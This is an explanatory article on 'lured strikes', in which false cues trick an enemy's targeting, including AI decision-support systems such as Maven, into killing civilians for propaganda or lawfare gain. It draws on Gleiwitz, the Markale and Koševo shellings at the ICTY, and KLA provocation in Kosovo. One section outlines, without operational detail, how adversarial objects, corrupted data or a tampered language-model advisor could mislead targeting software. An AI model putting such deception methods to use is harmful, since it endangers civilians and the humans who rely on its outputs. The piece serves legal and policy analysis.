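# Luring automated targeting into striking civilians for propaganda or legal advantage

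## What a lured strike is and how it differs from shielding and staging

A lured strike is an attack on civilians that the attacker's enemy deliberately caused by making the civilians look like a valid military target. One side presents the other with a false cue. A cue is any sign on which a targeting decision rests, such as the look of an object, a radio signal, gunfire from a rooftop or an informant's report. The other side treats the cue as genuine and attacks, killing civilians. The side that created the cue then publicises the deaths in the media, in diplomacy or in court.

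The motive for a lured strike is political. In the Lieber Institute's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Jonathan Kwik, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute in The Hague, lists "redirecting violence toward civilians" among the uses he foresees for tricks against military AI. He argues that an army loses legitimacy when it kills civilians, especially if its own weapons seem to have malfunctioned, and that it may then withdraw those weapons. This is an argument about incentives, which Kwik illustrates with an invented story in which AI sentry guns mistake toy turtles for rifles.

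A lure can work without a computer. Gunfire from a crowded house, for example, can mislead a pilot. But armies now rely heavily on automated targeting, which uses software to find, classify or recommend targets, so the side setting the lure can also try to fool the software. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States used the Maven platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war in Iran.

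### Tactics that resemble it

Several other practices also involve deception or civilian deaths, and they are easy to confuse. Asking who fires, who misunderstands the situation, and who benefits helps distinguish them.

| Practice | Who fires on civilians | Deceived party | Who gains, and how |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lured strike | The enemy of the side that set the lure | The enemy, about what the target is | The luring side, from the deaths |
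| Human shielding | Nobody, if it works | Nobody: the military target is real | The shielding side, because its enemy holds fire |
| Ordinary decoy | Nobody: the enemy fires on a dummy | The enemy, about what the dummy is | The side with the decoy, because the enemy wastes its fire |
| Provocation | The enemy, in reprisal for an attack | Often nobody: the enemy may know it is hitting civilians | The provoking side, from outrage or outside help |
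| Staged incident | The staging side, or nobody if the attack is fake | The public and foreign governments, about who fired or whether anyone did | The staging side, because its enemy takes the blame |
| Exploitation of an honest mistake | The enemy, in error | The enemy, though nobody set out to deceive it | The side that publicises the deaths |

Human shielding and lured strikes are distinct in theory but can be hard to tell apart in practice. Vestner (2019), in *Addressing the Use of Human Shields*, describes shielding as placing civilians next to military targets, or military targets next to civilians, to prevent an attack. The enemy must then choose between holding fire, which gives up a military advantage and may expose its own troops, and attacking, which kills civilians and may reduce its support at home and abroad even if the attack is lawful. Vestner also points out that the more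 civilians an attack would kill, the better the shield deters it, and the more blame falls on an attacker who goes ahead anyway. A commander who uses shields can therefore benefit whether or not the enemy attacks. Because a failed shield and a successful lure may cause the same destruction, telling them apart depends on whether the commander wanted to prevent the strike or draw it, and few commanders record that.

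A 2008 incident in Afghanistan is hard to classify because the Taliban's motive is uncertain. Dunlap (2009), in *Lawfare*, repeats an American official's account that the Taliban held a wedding party hostage while shooting at American troops, in order to "draw airstrikes on civilians" and stir up anger against the United States. If the official was right about the motive, the Taliban were trying to bring about a lured strike, with real gunfire as the cue. If the fighters only wanted cover, they were using human shields. Charles Dunlap, then a major general and one of the US Air Force's most senior lawyers, gives no evidence of the motive beyond the word of the official, who spoke for one of the two sides.

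A lured strike makes harmless people look military. A dummy tank in an empty field also makes something harmless look military, but nobody objects to it because there are no people in it. Most ordinary military deception does the opposite and makes military things look harmless. Vestner notes that the law of war permits camouflage, even when it makes military equipment look like a civilian object. The law does forbid misuse of the Red Cross emblem. The Lieber Institute's *Can AI Teach Itself to Abuse IHL-Protected Indicators?* (2025) explains that this is because such misuse destroys trust in the whole system of protection. The law also forbids perfidy, which is killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by first making him believe that the law of war protects the deceiver, or obliges the deceiver to protect him.

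A false cue can also prevent a strike the way a human shield would, without any civilians being present. Kwik's Lieber Institute article describes a hypothetical trick that makes an enemy's surveillance software register dozens of civilians around a military asset, so that the enemy calls off an attack it could lawfully have made.

### Where a false cue can enter the targeting chain

In a targeting chain, software classifies data from sensors and databases, which leads to a recommended target. In the next step, human review, a person checks the proposed target and can refuse it before the strike. Maven, which the data company Palantir builds for the Pentagon, is a real example of such a chain. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by the civilian harm monitoring group Airwars, follows an invented one in which an army comes to suspect a 30-year-old man called Christo.

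Automated targeting starts with data, which can include drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents. US Central Command's version of Maven had 179 data sources in 2024, according to CSIS, which cites reporting by Katrina Manson. A false cue may be something a sensor picks up, such as an object or a transmission, or a record someone entered earlier, such as an informant's tip or the listed use of a building. Bresnick and Probasco (2026) warn in *The Data Is the Target* that depending on large amounts of data makes corrupting that data a possible military strategy.

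Software then classifies what it detects. Maven's computer-vision models find possible targets in live drone or satellite video, and a yellow box appears around them on the user's screen. Other systems classify people. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these, Israel's Lavender. According to intelligence analysts who spoke to reporters, Lavender scores individuals on their phone calls, message metadata, social-media contacts and frequent changes of address. In the Airwars story, Christo scores seven out of ten, which is the threshold for being classified as a member of the enemy army.

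A false cue works at this stage if the software misreads it. People standing next to an adversarial object, which is made so that an AI classifier mistakes it for something else, would see nothing wrong. But a classifier can also mistake a civilian for a fighter when nobody has interfered, for example because the civilian changes address often, as many do in a war zone. Lured strikes are therefore hard to identify afterwards, since the same wrong label could come from a trick or an ordinary fault.

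At the next stage, Maven can recommend and rank the aircraft or other weapons available for a strike, and the user compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. Some targeting platforms like Maven now include large language models that an analyst can talk to about the battlefield. Kwik raises the possibility that an enemy could tamper with such a model to bias its advice. That advice would cause harm when an operator acted on it.

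Human review comes next. In the Airwars story, the analyst has three minutes for it. Software has translated an intercepted text message as "launching soon", but the analyst doesn't speak the dialect and the translator is unavailable. The analyst looks at only some of the evidence and confirms the score. A false cue from the start of the chain can look like a finding by the time it reaches the reviewer, and several pieces of evidence may seem to agree when they all come from one planted sign. But a reviewer with many independent sources has more chances to notice that one of them doesn't fit.

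CSIS and Airwars disagree about how good the review is in real operations. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour, while Airwars thinks human oversight is steadily disappearing. Neither gives error rates. CSIS relied partly on Palantir's documentation, and Airwars wrote a narrative account.

The speed is better documented. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, roughly 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. A rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours is about one every 86 seconds. This gives an idea of how many decisions a single day can hold, but not of how much attention each target got, because many people work in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list beforehand.

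After the strike, the attacker assesses its effects. A false cue can no longer cause the attack at this stage, but the attacker may only now discover that the cue was false. By then, the other side's pictures may be all over the news.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Maven is a decision-support system, which means that it recommends targets to people, who decide whether to attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC 2026). Wood and colleagues count anti-radar missiles as autonomous weapons and note that such weapons have existed for decades. Some newer drones can switch from human control to autonomy in mid-flight. For instance, the Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Drones sells a module that keeps a drone on its target after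 it loses contact with its operator.

To lure an autonomous weapon into a strike, a false cue only has to fool the machine, but with a decision-support system it must also fool a person. American commanders emphasize that person's role. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in a March 2026 post, quoted in *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." IAPS's policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems* warns, however, that these systems can lead to misidentified targets "even where a human remains formally in control". Both statements can be true, because a person can base the final decision on a false cue.

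### The law, and the uses of legal complaint

Whichever kind of system is used, the ICRC holds that the humans who use it, not the machine, must obey international humanitarian law, the body of law that limits how wars may be fought. Three of that law's principles apply directly to a lured strike.

Distinction requires the parties to tell civilians from fighters, and civilian objects from military ones, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage he anticipates. As Dunlap stresses, it does not demand zero civilian casualties. The rule on precautions requires an attacker to do what is feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and to call the attack off if the target turns out to be civilian. William Boothby, a retired Royal Air Force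 lawyer, adds in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026) that parties must also take precautions against the effects of attacks, a duty that applies to the side under fire.

One side's crimes do not release the other from these duties. Vestner cites a provision to that effect in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. So an army that knows its enemy uses civilians in this way must still check its targets, and may have to check them more carefully.

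Proportionality depends on what the attacker expected, and precautions on what the attacker could feasibly have found out. An army that did all the feasible checking and was still deceived by a false cue may therefore have broken no rule, however many people died. A lured strike exploits the fact that the army will still look guilty, because the footage shows dead civilians and the army's defence is in intelligence files that it may not want to publish.

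Turning a lured strike to advantage is a form of lawfare. Dunlap gave the word its current meaning in 2001, when he defined it as "the use of law as a weapon of war". His later definition covers both the use and the misuse of law as "a substitute for traditional military means" to achieve a military goal. He intended the word to be neutral, and his *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?* gives American examples that harmed nobody. In one, the United States bought exclusive rights to certain commercial satellite images in 2001, which kept them out of enemy hands in Afghanistan without the use of force.

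His 2009 article deals more with hostile uses. He argued that the Taliban and al-Qaeda were using publicity about unintended civilian deaths as a kind of air defence. He also thought NATO had made things worse in 2008, when a spokesman announced that the alliance would not strike if even one civilian casualty was likely. In Dunlap's view, this told the enemy how to avoid or manipulate airstrikes. Apart from the wedding party, he mostly describes the enemy exploiting honest mistakes, which did not require anyone to plant a cue.

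The meaning of "lawfare" has since shifted. Stephens writes in *The Age of Lawfare* that the word has "no real fixed definition", and people often use it to dismiss a legal complaint they dislike. The journalist and lawyer Scott Horton accused lawfare theorists of treating lawyers who bring war-related claims as little better than terrorists. Dunlap concedes that the word is used this way but rejects that use. He writes that most people who go to court over such matters do so properly.

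His concession applies to lured strikes as well. The family of someone killed in an airstrike may have a good case, and an army can still dismiss it as lawfare. An army that killed civilians through carelessness also gains a lot if the public believes the enemy baited it. An allegation of luring from the side that fired is therefore weak evidence without some independent sign that someone planted a false cue to get civilians killed.

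### No confirmed case involving AI

A limited search of news coverage in early December 2026 found no publicly confirmed lured strike involving an AI system, though a more thorough search might find one. The two lawyers who come closest to the subject treat it as hypothetical. Kwik says his turtle story is fictional, although he thinks it could happen with current technology. Boothby asks who would be responsible if a defensive AI system caused an enemy weapon to attack civilians.

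The absence of a public case is some evidence that no such strike has happened, though probably weak evidence. The side that set a lure would want to hide it. The side that fired might never learn of it, and if it did, might keep quiet to avoid revealing a weakness in its system. But an army with good proof that it had been tricked would have a strong reason to publish it, since the proof would shift the blame.

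For now, the evidence has to come from analogues. Older cases without AI, in which people deceived others or were accused of it, can show the motive and how hard it is to prove. They include faked attacks, provocations, false tips, and fighters who allegedly drew aircraft onto civilians. Evidence about the role of software comes from experiments on classifiers and from real strikes, such as the one on a school in Minab, Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) discusses that strike in the context of the American military's growing use of AI.

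## Gleiwitz and Sarajevo: staged attacks and accusations of staging

On the evening of 31 August 1939, a small team of SS men posing as Polish insurgents seized a German radio transmitter at Gleiwitz, near the Polish border. Germany invaded Poland the next morning. Gleiwitz is among the clearest staged incidents on record, largely because the team's leader described it under oath.

At Nuremberg in December 1945, an American prosecutor read aloud an affidavit by Alfred Naujocks, an officer in the SS security service (*NT Vol IV*). Naujocks swore that Reinhard Heydrich, the chief of the security police, had ordered the Gleiwitz operation about three weeks beforehand because the foreign press and German propaganda needed "actual proof" of Polish attacks. The team was to hold the radio station long enough for a Polish speaker to broadcast a speech. The Gestapo, whose code name for such victims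 was "Canned Goods", would supply a body. Naujocks received a man who was unconscious but still breathing, with blood smeared across his face, and had him laid at the station entrance.

HistoryNet identifies the man as Franciszek Honiok, a 43-year-old farmer known for supporting Polish causes, whom the Gestapo had arrested the day before. Naujocks's affidavit describes a broadcast of three to four minutes, but according to HistoryNet only the first nine words went out, and only to the Gleiwitz district. Naujocks also denied that he or his men had shot Honiok, though he had a clear motive to deny it. The failed broadcast made no difference to the propaganda, because German newspapers and radio stations were ready to run the story anyway.

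At Gleiwitz, the Germans supplied the attackers, the victim and the story, and Poland fired nothing. A lured strike differs because the enemy must actually fire after being misled about the target. In Sarajevo, half a century later, someone did fire, but the two sides disagreed about who it was.

### The shell in Markale market

Bosnian Serb forces encircled Sarajevo in 1992, and the Bosnian government's army defended it. Much of the evidence about the shelling comes from the trial of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the besieging corps from September 1992 to August 1994. The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a UN court in The Hague, tried him. Its trial judgment, *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), covers both the law and a long series of individual attacks.

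Around noon on 5 February 1994, a single explosion in the crowded Markale market killed more than 60 people and injured more than 140. The Bosnian Serb army denied responsibility and demanded that a joint military commission start work by eight the next morning. When no commission met, the army's general staff took this as confirmation and announced that it was "certain" the other side had "planned and realized this horrible massacre". A Serb intelligence officer later said the commission had not met because nobody could guarantee the safety of the Serb officers who would have taken part.

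Galić's lawyers made the accusation more cautiously at trial. According to the ICTY judgment, they argued that the shell could have come from government territory, and that certain government units were psychologically capable of firing on their own side and may have wanted international sympathy.

There were some grounds for suspecting that motive. *The "Mortar Massacres"* (2018), a journal article first printed in 2004, argues that indiscriminate artillery fire caused only a small fraction of the war's civilian deaths, but that footage of the carnage had a disproportionate effect on Western governments. On at least three occasions, explosions in Sarajevo brought immediate international intervention. *Separate and Partially Dissenting Opinion of Judge Nieto-Navia* (2003), by one of the three trial judges, notes that after Markale the Serbs had to move their heavy weapons 20 kilometres outside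 the city. The government side clearly gained from the massacre, but it would have gained just as much if a Serb crew had fired the shell, so its gain could not show who was responsible.

### What investigators could measure

French soldiers serving with the UN reached the market within a couple of hours. They found a crater that showed no sign of tampering, with the tail-fin of a mortar shell embedded in it. They dug out the fin, which came from a 120 mm shell, a type that both armies used. The digging enlarged the crater, whose slope was the best evidence of how steeply the shell had come down.

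The steepness mattered because a shell that falls almost vertically has usually not flown far. About an hour later another UN officer, Captain Verdy, estimated an angle of about 80 degrees, which suggested that the mortar was on the government's side of the line. He had made a mathematical error. Nieto-Navia explains that Verdy could not measure the angle directly because the French team had disturbed the crater. Instead, he worked out the direction of fire and estimated the lowest angle at which a shell from that direction would clear a nearby building. Because he had the direction wrong, his estimate of the angle was also unreliable.

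A special UN team of artillery experts rejected his result and concluded that the shell had come from the north-northeast, on a bearing between 18.5 and 23.6 degrees. The local investigators' figure of 18 degrees, give or take five, agreed well with this. Along that line the government's front was about 2,300 metres from the market and the Serb front about 2,600, so if the shell had flown farther than 2,600 metres, Serb forces had fired it.

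The UN team's report of 15 February 1994 concluded that either side could have fired the mortar. Two of its officers measured the angle of descent at between 53 and 62 degrees six days after the explosion, but the team considered the crater too disturbed for a reliable finding. Allowing for every possible trajectory, it placed the mortar anywhere from 300 to 5,551 metres away. Correcting Verdy's error therefore removed a piece of evidence against the government but did not implicate the Serbs.

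Even a perfect measurement of the angle would have left a problem. Mortar crews control the range partly by adding up to six extra propellant charges, and the same angle can mean very different distances. The ICTY judgment gives these figures for a 120 mm shell fired over level ground:

| Extra charges | Launch angle | Landing angle | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85° | 85.3° | No more than 275 m |
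| 6 | 85° | 86.2° | Just over 1,160 m |
| 1 | 45° | About 47° | No more than 1,574 m |
| 6 | 45° | About 56° | More than 6,400 m |

### How the majority worked out the distance

At trial, experts for both sides used a clue that earlier investigators had ignored, the depth to which the tail-fin had buried itself. A mortar shell that explodes on contact throws its own fin backwards at roughly 150 metres per second. If the shell is travelling more slowly than that, the fin flies back out. At Markale the fin carried on into the ground, so the shell must have been going faster, and the depth of the hole shows roughly how much faster:

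*impact speed = 150 m/s + the speed the fin needed to dig its hole*

Berko Zečević, a local explosives expert, had measured a depth of 20 to 25 centimetres the day after the explosion. He put the second term at about 50 m/s, for a total of at least 200 m/s. He thought a shell could reach that speed only with four or more extra charges. Such a shell, falling at 65 degrees, the steepest angle the majority thought possible, would have flown more than 4,500 metres.

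The defence's expert first calculated that, for the fin to end up where investigators said they found it, the shell must have hit the ground at 528.8 m/s, which no known mortar can achieve. But he had assumed that the market stood on solid concrete. When he recalculated for thin asphalt over gravel, he got about 268 m/s. A 120 mm mortar can come close to that with a full charge if fired from 500 metres above the target. The hills on the Serb side were about that high, so the correction hurt the defence.

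The two judges in the majority, Alphons Orie and Amin El Mahdi, then tested the result with assumptions that favoured Galić. They supposed that the fin had penetrated only 10 centimetres, and they ignored the asphalt. The fin would then have needed 57 m/s to penetrate that far, which gives the shell an impact speed of 207 m/s. Reaching that speed would have taken at least three extra charges, and three were just enough with the shell gaining speed as it descended from higher ground. At 65 degrees, it would still have flown about 3.6 kilometres, which puts the mortar a kilometre behind the Serb front.

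A resident reported hearing a heavy weapon fire from behind a Serb position to the northeast. A Serb colonel confirmed to UN investigators that his side had 120 mm mortars in that area but denied that they had fired this round. He added that his side had fired 30,000 to 40,000 rounds into the city in the previous year, and wondered why the UN was so concerned about one.

The majority found beyond reasonable doubt that the shell came from Serb-held territory. It said the idea that government forces had shelled their own civilians was unreasonable and "contrary to the material facts proved".

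The majority also found that the crew had aimed at the market, but the evidence for this looks thinner. Ten to twelve shells had landed in the area over the previous four months, which suggested to the majority that Serb crews could have recorded the range in advance. But John Hamill, one of the UN's artillery experts, said that hitting the market with a first round would have been a "fluke". The defence experts argued that, given those odds, whoever fired could not have meant to hit it. This is a fair point against a finding of deliberate murder, but it also weakens the claim of staging, because a government crew would also have had to hit the market with its only shot, and its odds would have been better only if its mortar was much closer.

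### The dissent

Nieto-Navia agreed with his colleagues about the type of shell and the direction it came from, but he disputed their figures for its angle and for how deep the fin had gone into the ground. He accepted that if the angle was no more than 65 degrees and the depth was 20 to 25 centimetres, the mortar must have been well inside Serb territory.

Three of the four results behind the 65-degree limit came from people who measured the crater after the French soldiers had dug in it. The defence experts calculated the fourth years later from the size of the elliptical marks around the crater. Only the local investigators had recorded those dimensions, and they put the crater's depth at 9 centimetres, while a UN sergeant found 11. Another UN officer, Major John Russell, had measured 67 to 73 degrees on the day of the attack, by a method he did not disclose. The majority wrote that the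 UN team had endorsed the lower angles in its report. Nieto-Navia correctly objected that it had not, because the team had explicitly said those measurements were not accurate enough to support a finding.

The figure for the fin's depth also came from a single source, and was again obtained after the digging. Nieto-Navia calculated that if the fin had been only three centimetres less deep, the flight could have been about 800 metres shorter.

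Nieto-Navia could not say how much difference all this would make, because the trial record held no firing distances for landing angles between 65 and 85 degrees. Adjusting the majority's most cautious figure, 3.6 kilometres, for a steeper descent gives roughly 3.4 kilometres at 67 degrees and 2.6 at 73, ignoring changes in air resistance. On this estimate, Russell's steepest reading combined with the shallowest hole would bring the mortar only as close as the Serb front line, which was 300 metres farther from the market than the government's line. Proper firing tables might change this somewhat, but for the shell to have come from the government side, the errors would all have to be in the same direction and quite large.

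Nieto-Navia concluded only that the prosecution had not proved Serb responsibility beyond reasonable doubt, a much smaller claim than the one the Bosnian Serb army made in 1994. The tribunal's appeals judges later upheld the majority's finding. Detektor's *Karadzic trial competing versions of the truth* (2016) mentions that Galić received a life sentence.

The dissent contains more evidence about events elsewhere in the city. It cites a senior UN representative who concluded that the government army sometimes attacked the Serbs to draw return fire and make them look bad in the world's press. Another believed he had watched the army stage an attack on the Bosnian Presidency during a British official's visit. Both men were interpreting events, and neither had a confession to support his view. But they were outsiders who worked in Sarajevo, and their testimony is better evidence than a denial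 from the besieging army.

### Mortars at Koševo hospital

It was an open question whether government forces were drawing fire onto Koševo, one of Sarajevo's two main hospitals. Serb forces shelled it regularly, and government mortars fired from its grounds or close by, as the prosecution conceded. The ICTY judgment describes how a British sergeant delivering fuel in January 1993 arrived earlier than expected and saw soldiers firing a mortar from the back of a truck. On other days, soldiers had stopped him a short distance away, where he heard firing, but he found no trace of it once they let him in. A British officer escorting another convoy saw five rounds fired, and half an hour later mortar, artillery and anti-aircraft fire hit the hospital.

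The crew could easily have driven a truck away in half an hour. If they had left, the return fire could hit only the hospital, and the outcome would look very much like a lured strike, even though a real mortar had prompted the fire.

The judges found that the outgoing fire "may have provoked" Serb counter-fire, but they did not find that anyone fired from the hospital in order to get it shelled, and they could not establish who was responsible. The government's corps commander denied ordering mortars to fire from civilian buildings. A British officer thought it "very plausible" that the crews belonged to a radical unit outside the normal chain of command. The secrecy is weak evidence of intent, since a crew using the hospital as a shield would hide from the UN just as carefully as a crew trying to get it hit.

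The judges found that some of the Serb fire may have been aimed at the mortars. They could not determine which deaths and damage came from those exchanges, and they did not rule on whether that fire was lawful. They found that other fire had struck the hospital buildings directly with no possible military target, and they counted it among the unlawful attacks on civilians. A UN observer named Harding had inspected the damage and found that anti-tank or armour-piercing rounds had hit the building too high up to have struck a mortar on the ground. According to UN sources, the shelling had begun before any government mortar fired from the site.

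Serb gunners told a Canadian officer that they fired on the hospital deliberately, because somebody had told them the government army was using it as a barracks. The judgment does not identify who told them. An unchecked tip like this is what a side setting a lure would want to plant, but it could just as easily have come from rumour or the gunners' own commanders.

Provocation would not have excused them anyway, because the ICTY judges applied the usual rule that one side's failings do not release the other from its duties. To prove the crime of attacking civilians when a victim's status was in doubt, the prosecution must show that no reasonable person in the attacker's position could have taken the victim for a combatant. Under that test, a planted cue that convincingly made a civilian look like a combatant would be a better excuse than the earlier presence of a mortar that had left half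 an hour before the attack.

Nieto-Navia dissented on Koševo too. He pointed to the mortars inside the hospital grounds and tanks in a complex across the street, and held that the prosecution had not ruled out a military target.

### Why the scene seldom settles the matter

A shelled market or hospital looks much the same whether the attackers meant to kill civilians, missed another target, or fired back at a mortar that had already moved. It may also look the same if the victims' own side fired. Crater analysis can sometimes confirm or rule out that the victims' side fired, because it locates the weapon, but it can't show why the crew fired. Showing that a side deliberately drew the fire requires evidence from before the strike, such as the times of outgoing rounds, as well as evidence of purpose. There is little to suggest this happened at Markale. A UN liaison officer testified that there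 was no particular military objective in the area.

But accusations of staging are easy to make. The day before Markale, three shells killed at least eight civilians in the Sarajevo suburb of Dobrinja. The defence experts claimed that one shell had fallen almost vertically, from a mortar as little as 300 metres away and therefore on government territory. They had judged the angle from a photograph taken from directly above the fin. The ICTY judges rejected the claim, noting that the shell had left long, stretched marks on the ground, which a near-vertical fall does not do. Nieto-Navia, despite his doubts about Markale, did not dissent on this point.

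Radovan Karadžić, the Bosnian Serbs' political leader, used the same defence at his trial. He blamed some of the shelling on Bosnian Muslims themselves, Egypt Independent reports. One of his witnesses, the former parliamentary president Momčilo Krajišnik, said that Serb forces only "returned fire when provoked", according to Detektor. The two claims cannot both be true of the same shell. The judges found instead that Bosnian Serb leaders had a common plan to terrorise the city's civilians by sniping and shelling, according to IBTimes UK's *Radovan Karadzic guilty of Srebrenica genocide and crimes against humanity*.

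Some such accusations may have been true. *The “Mortar Massacres”* cites *New York Times* reports from 1994 and 1995 headlined "Bosnia Army Said to Shell Its Own Area" and "Investigation Concludes Bosnian Government Snipers Shot at Civilians". But the article also quotes the Galić judges, on a different shelling, saying that "a mere hypothesis is not a basis for reasonable doubt". An accuser needs some fact about the particular attack, not just the other side's general reputation for dirty tricks.

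Sometimes a participant supplies that fact. Gleiwitz is a clear case mainly because Naujocks described his part in it. In Kosovo, a few years after Markale, rebel leaders admitted to provoking reprisals, so their purpose is far easier to establish than that of the mortar crews at Koševo.

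## Kosovo, 1998–99: provoking reprisals to bring in NATO

Late in 1997 the Kosovo Liberation Army (KLA), an ethnic Albanian rebel group, began regularly shooting Serbian policemen in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia. The rebels could not hope to defeat the Serbian forces, and expected them to take revenge on Albanian civilians. The Serbian forces had left Kosovo by June 1999, after a NATO bombing campaign.

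In *The Moral Hazard of Humanitarian Intervention* (2008), Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argues that the rebels deliberately provoked reprisals against their own people by attacking the police. He thinks they did this because they needed foreign help to win and expected civilian deaths to bring it.

### Intervention as a kind of insurance

Moral hazard, a term from insurance, means that protection against a loss can make people less careful to avoid it, or even tempt them to cause it. In Kuperman's example, a driver insured against car theft may recklessly park somewhere cheaper but less secure. If the policy pays more than the car is worth, the driver may fraudulently arrange for someone to steal it. Even uncertain protection can have this effect. Kuperman notes that lenders take excessive risks with financially unstable countries because the International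 Monetary Fund often, though not always, bails those countries out.

In Kuperman's analogy, an ethnic group that fears massacre or expulsion is the insured party, and the foreign powers that might rescue it are the insurers. Leaders who expect a rescue may start a rebellion they would otherwise have avoided. Some recklessly hope that outsiders will deter or stop reprisals, while others provoke reprisals deliberately. He argues that in both cases help usually comes too late or is too weak to save many of the civilians.

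Kuperman counts any foreign action taken mainly to protect civilians, from public condemnation to invasion, as humanitarian intervention. Veronika Bílková, of the Institute of International Relations in Prague, objects to this definition in *Some Caution, Please* (2012) and counts only the threat or use of force, because rebels would hardly risk a massacre for a diplomatic protest. But a protest can encourage rebels who hope for something stronger. Ibrahim Berisha, a Kosovo Albanian politician, told Kuperman that armed men in Kosovo had understood the harsher American rhetoric of 1996 and 1997 as a signal.

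### Four explanations for a hopeless rebellion

Kuperman cites a 1995 count in which only 22 of 268 disadvantaged ethnic or communal groups were fighting a substantial rebellion. He wanted to know why a group vulnerable to massacre would take up arms against a much stronger state, and he tested four explanations on Bosnia and Kosovo. He traced the leaders' decisions step by step, interviewed at least a dozen leaders from each place, and checked their accounts against press reports from the time and interviews with their political opponents.

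| Possible reason to rebel | What Kuperman found in Bosnia, 1992 | What he found in Kosovo, 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| The rebels did not believe the threat of reprisals | Serb leaders made the threat openly, and most Muslim leaders believed it | Pacifists and militants alike expected massive reprisals |
| They expected violence whatever they did | Muslims had full rights and were safe while Bosnia stayed in Yugoslavia | Albanians suffered oppression but little killing while they stayed peaceful |
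| They expected to win alone | The man in charge of buying arms knew they could not defend themselves | A KLA commander knew the attacks had no military value |
| They expected foreign help to let them win at a bearable cost | Leaders expected foreign states to recognise Bosnia and then defend it | A press report in 1993 already described a plan that relied on Western air cover |

Kuperman concludes that only the hope of intervention explains the rebellions in both Bosnia and Kosovo. In Bosnia, the Muslim leaders backed out of two compromises that might have prevented war. One would have kept Bosnia in a smaller Yugoslavia, and the other would have divided it into ethnic cantons before independence. Omer Behmen, a powerful figure in the ruling party, said the Muslims had to hold out until they could "bring in the international community". Most of the leaders expected several thousand deaths,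 as in Croatia's war the year before, but about 100,000 people died.

Bosnia supports only the part of Kuperman's theory about recklessness, at least for the period before the war. The Muslim leaders took care not to provoke the Serbs before foreign states recognised Bosnia, because they needed the world to see them as victims of aggression. The evidence that rebels set out to cause reprisals comes from Kosovo.

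Kuperman also lists a fifth explanation, that rebels have no group strategy and act out of frustration or internal rivalries, for instance. He doesn't test it because he considers his evidence for the fourth strong enough to make this unnecessary. That seems too quick, since angry people can also have a plan, and leaders who have won a war may remember it as better planned than it was. Both of his cases ended in rebellion and intervention, so they cannot show how often the hope of rescue leads to war. Kuperman calls them illustrations and leaves the wider test to later research.

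### From passive resistance to bombing

Albanians made up 80 to 90 per cent of Kosovo's population. In 1989 Serbia's leader, Slobodan Milošević, pushed through the abolition of the province's autonomy, and the authorities then removed Albanians from most government jobs. Led by Ibrahim Rugova, the Albanians responded with passive resistance. They boycotted state schools and elections, set up their own, and paid for them with taxes they collected from Albanians in Kosovo and abroad.

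Rugova defended this policy in 1992, saying it was "better to do nothing and stay alive than be massacred". Mehmet Kraja, who helped found Rugova's party, told Kuperman that they had rejected war "not because we were peaceful, but because it was impossible". Belgrade could call on about 34,000 police and armed reserves in the province. Until 1997, Albanian militants had a few hundred weapons at most.

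Nonviolence kept people alive but won little attention abroad. The Dayton agreement, which ended Bosnia's war in 1995, left Kosovo out. The journalist Veton Surroi warned in 1996 that if only war brought international attention, people in Kosovo who distrusted peaceful methods would conclude that they had to fight. The following year, a large supply of weapons became available in neighbouring Albania, and the KLA stepped up its attacks on the police.

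Serbian forces struck back in late February 1998, attacking a village and a compound in Drenica, a rebel stronghold, and killing about 75 Albanians, some of them civilians. Western governments imposed sanctions, and in June NATO held practice bombing raids in neighbouring Albania and Macedonia to deter Milošević. But the rebels intensified their offensive, and Serbian forces responded in kind. Later that month the American envoy Richard Holbrooke met KLA members in a village and was photographed with one of them. Lirak Celaj, a KLA fighter, later said that this had convinced him the United States and NATO would take the rebels' side.

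In October 1998 Holbrooke threatened air strikes, and Milošević agreed to a ceasefire and pulled back his troops. The KLA then reoccupied territory and resumed its attacks. Kuperman quotes confidential minutes of NATO's governing council that call the KLA "the main initiator of the violence" and describe "what appears to be a deliberate campaign of provocation". These minutes are better evidence than a memoir or a later interview because they date from the time and come from an alliance that soon fought on the KLA's side.

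On 15 January 1999 Serb security forces killed 45 Kosovo Albanians at the village of Račak. According to PBS, they were retaliating for a KLA attack on four policemen. William Walker, the American head of the international ceasefire monitors, spoke bluntly in public about the massacre. PBS's *Ambassador William Walker* credits his statements with helping to rouse international opinion and bring about peace talks at Rambouillet, in France. The American draft agreement offered Kosovo a referendum on independence after three years and gave NATO troops free passage throughout Yugoslavia. The rebels signed it and Belgrade refused, so NATO began bombing in late March.

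Serbian forces then went from fighting the rebels to emptying the province of Albanians. Brookings' *Winning Ugly* estimates that they drove out some 800,000 people and killed up to about 10,000, most of them civilians. After 78 days of NATO bombing, the Serbian forces began to leave, and a NATO-led force of 50,000 moved in. The Albanian refugees came back, and some took revenge by driving out most of Kosovo's Serbs.

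### Knowing that civilians would die, and wanting it

According to Kuperman, the KLA saw reprisal killings as "an interim goal", not just a consequence it had to accept. Some of the statements he quotes support this claim better than others.

Hashim Thaçi, a founder of the KLA and its political leader during the war, told the BBC that the rebels had known any armed action would bring ruthless retaliation. "We knew we were endangering civilian lives, too, a great number of lives," he said. Another KLA fighter said that the Serbs were certain to "take revenge on civilians" whenever the rebels acted. Both men admitted that they had expected reprisals, but neither said he wanted them.

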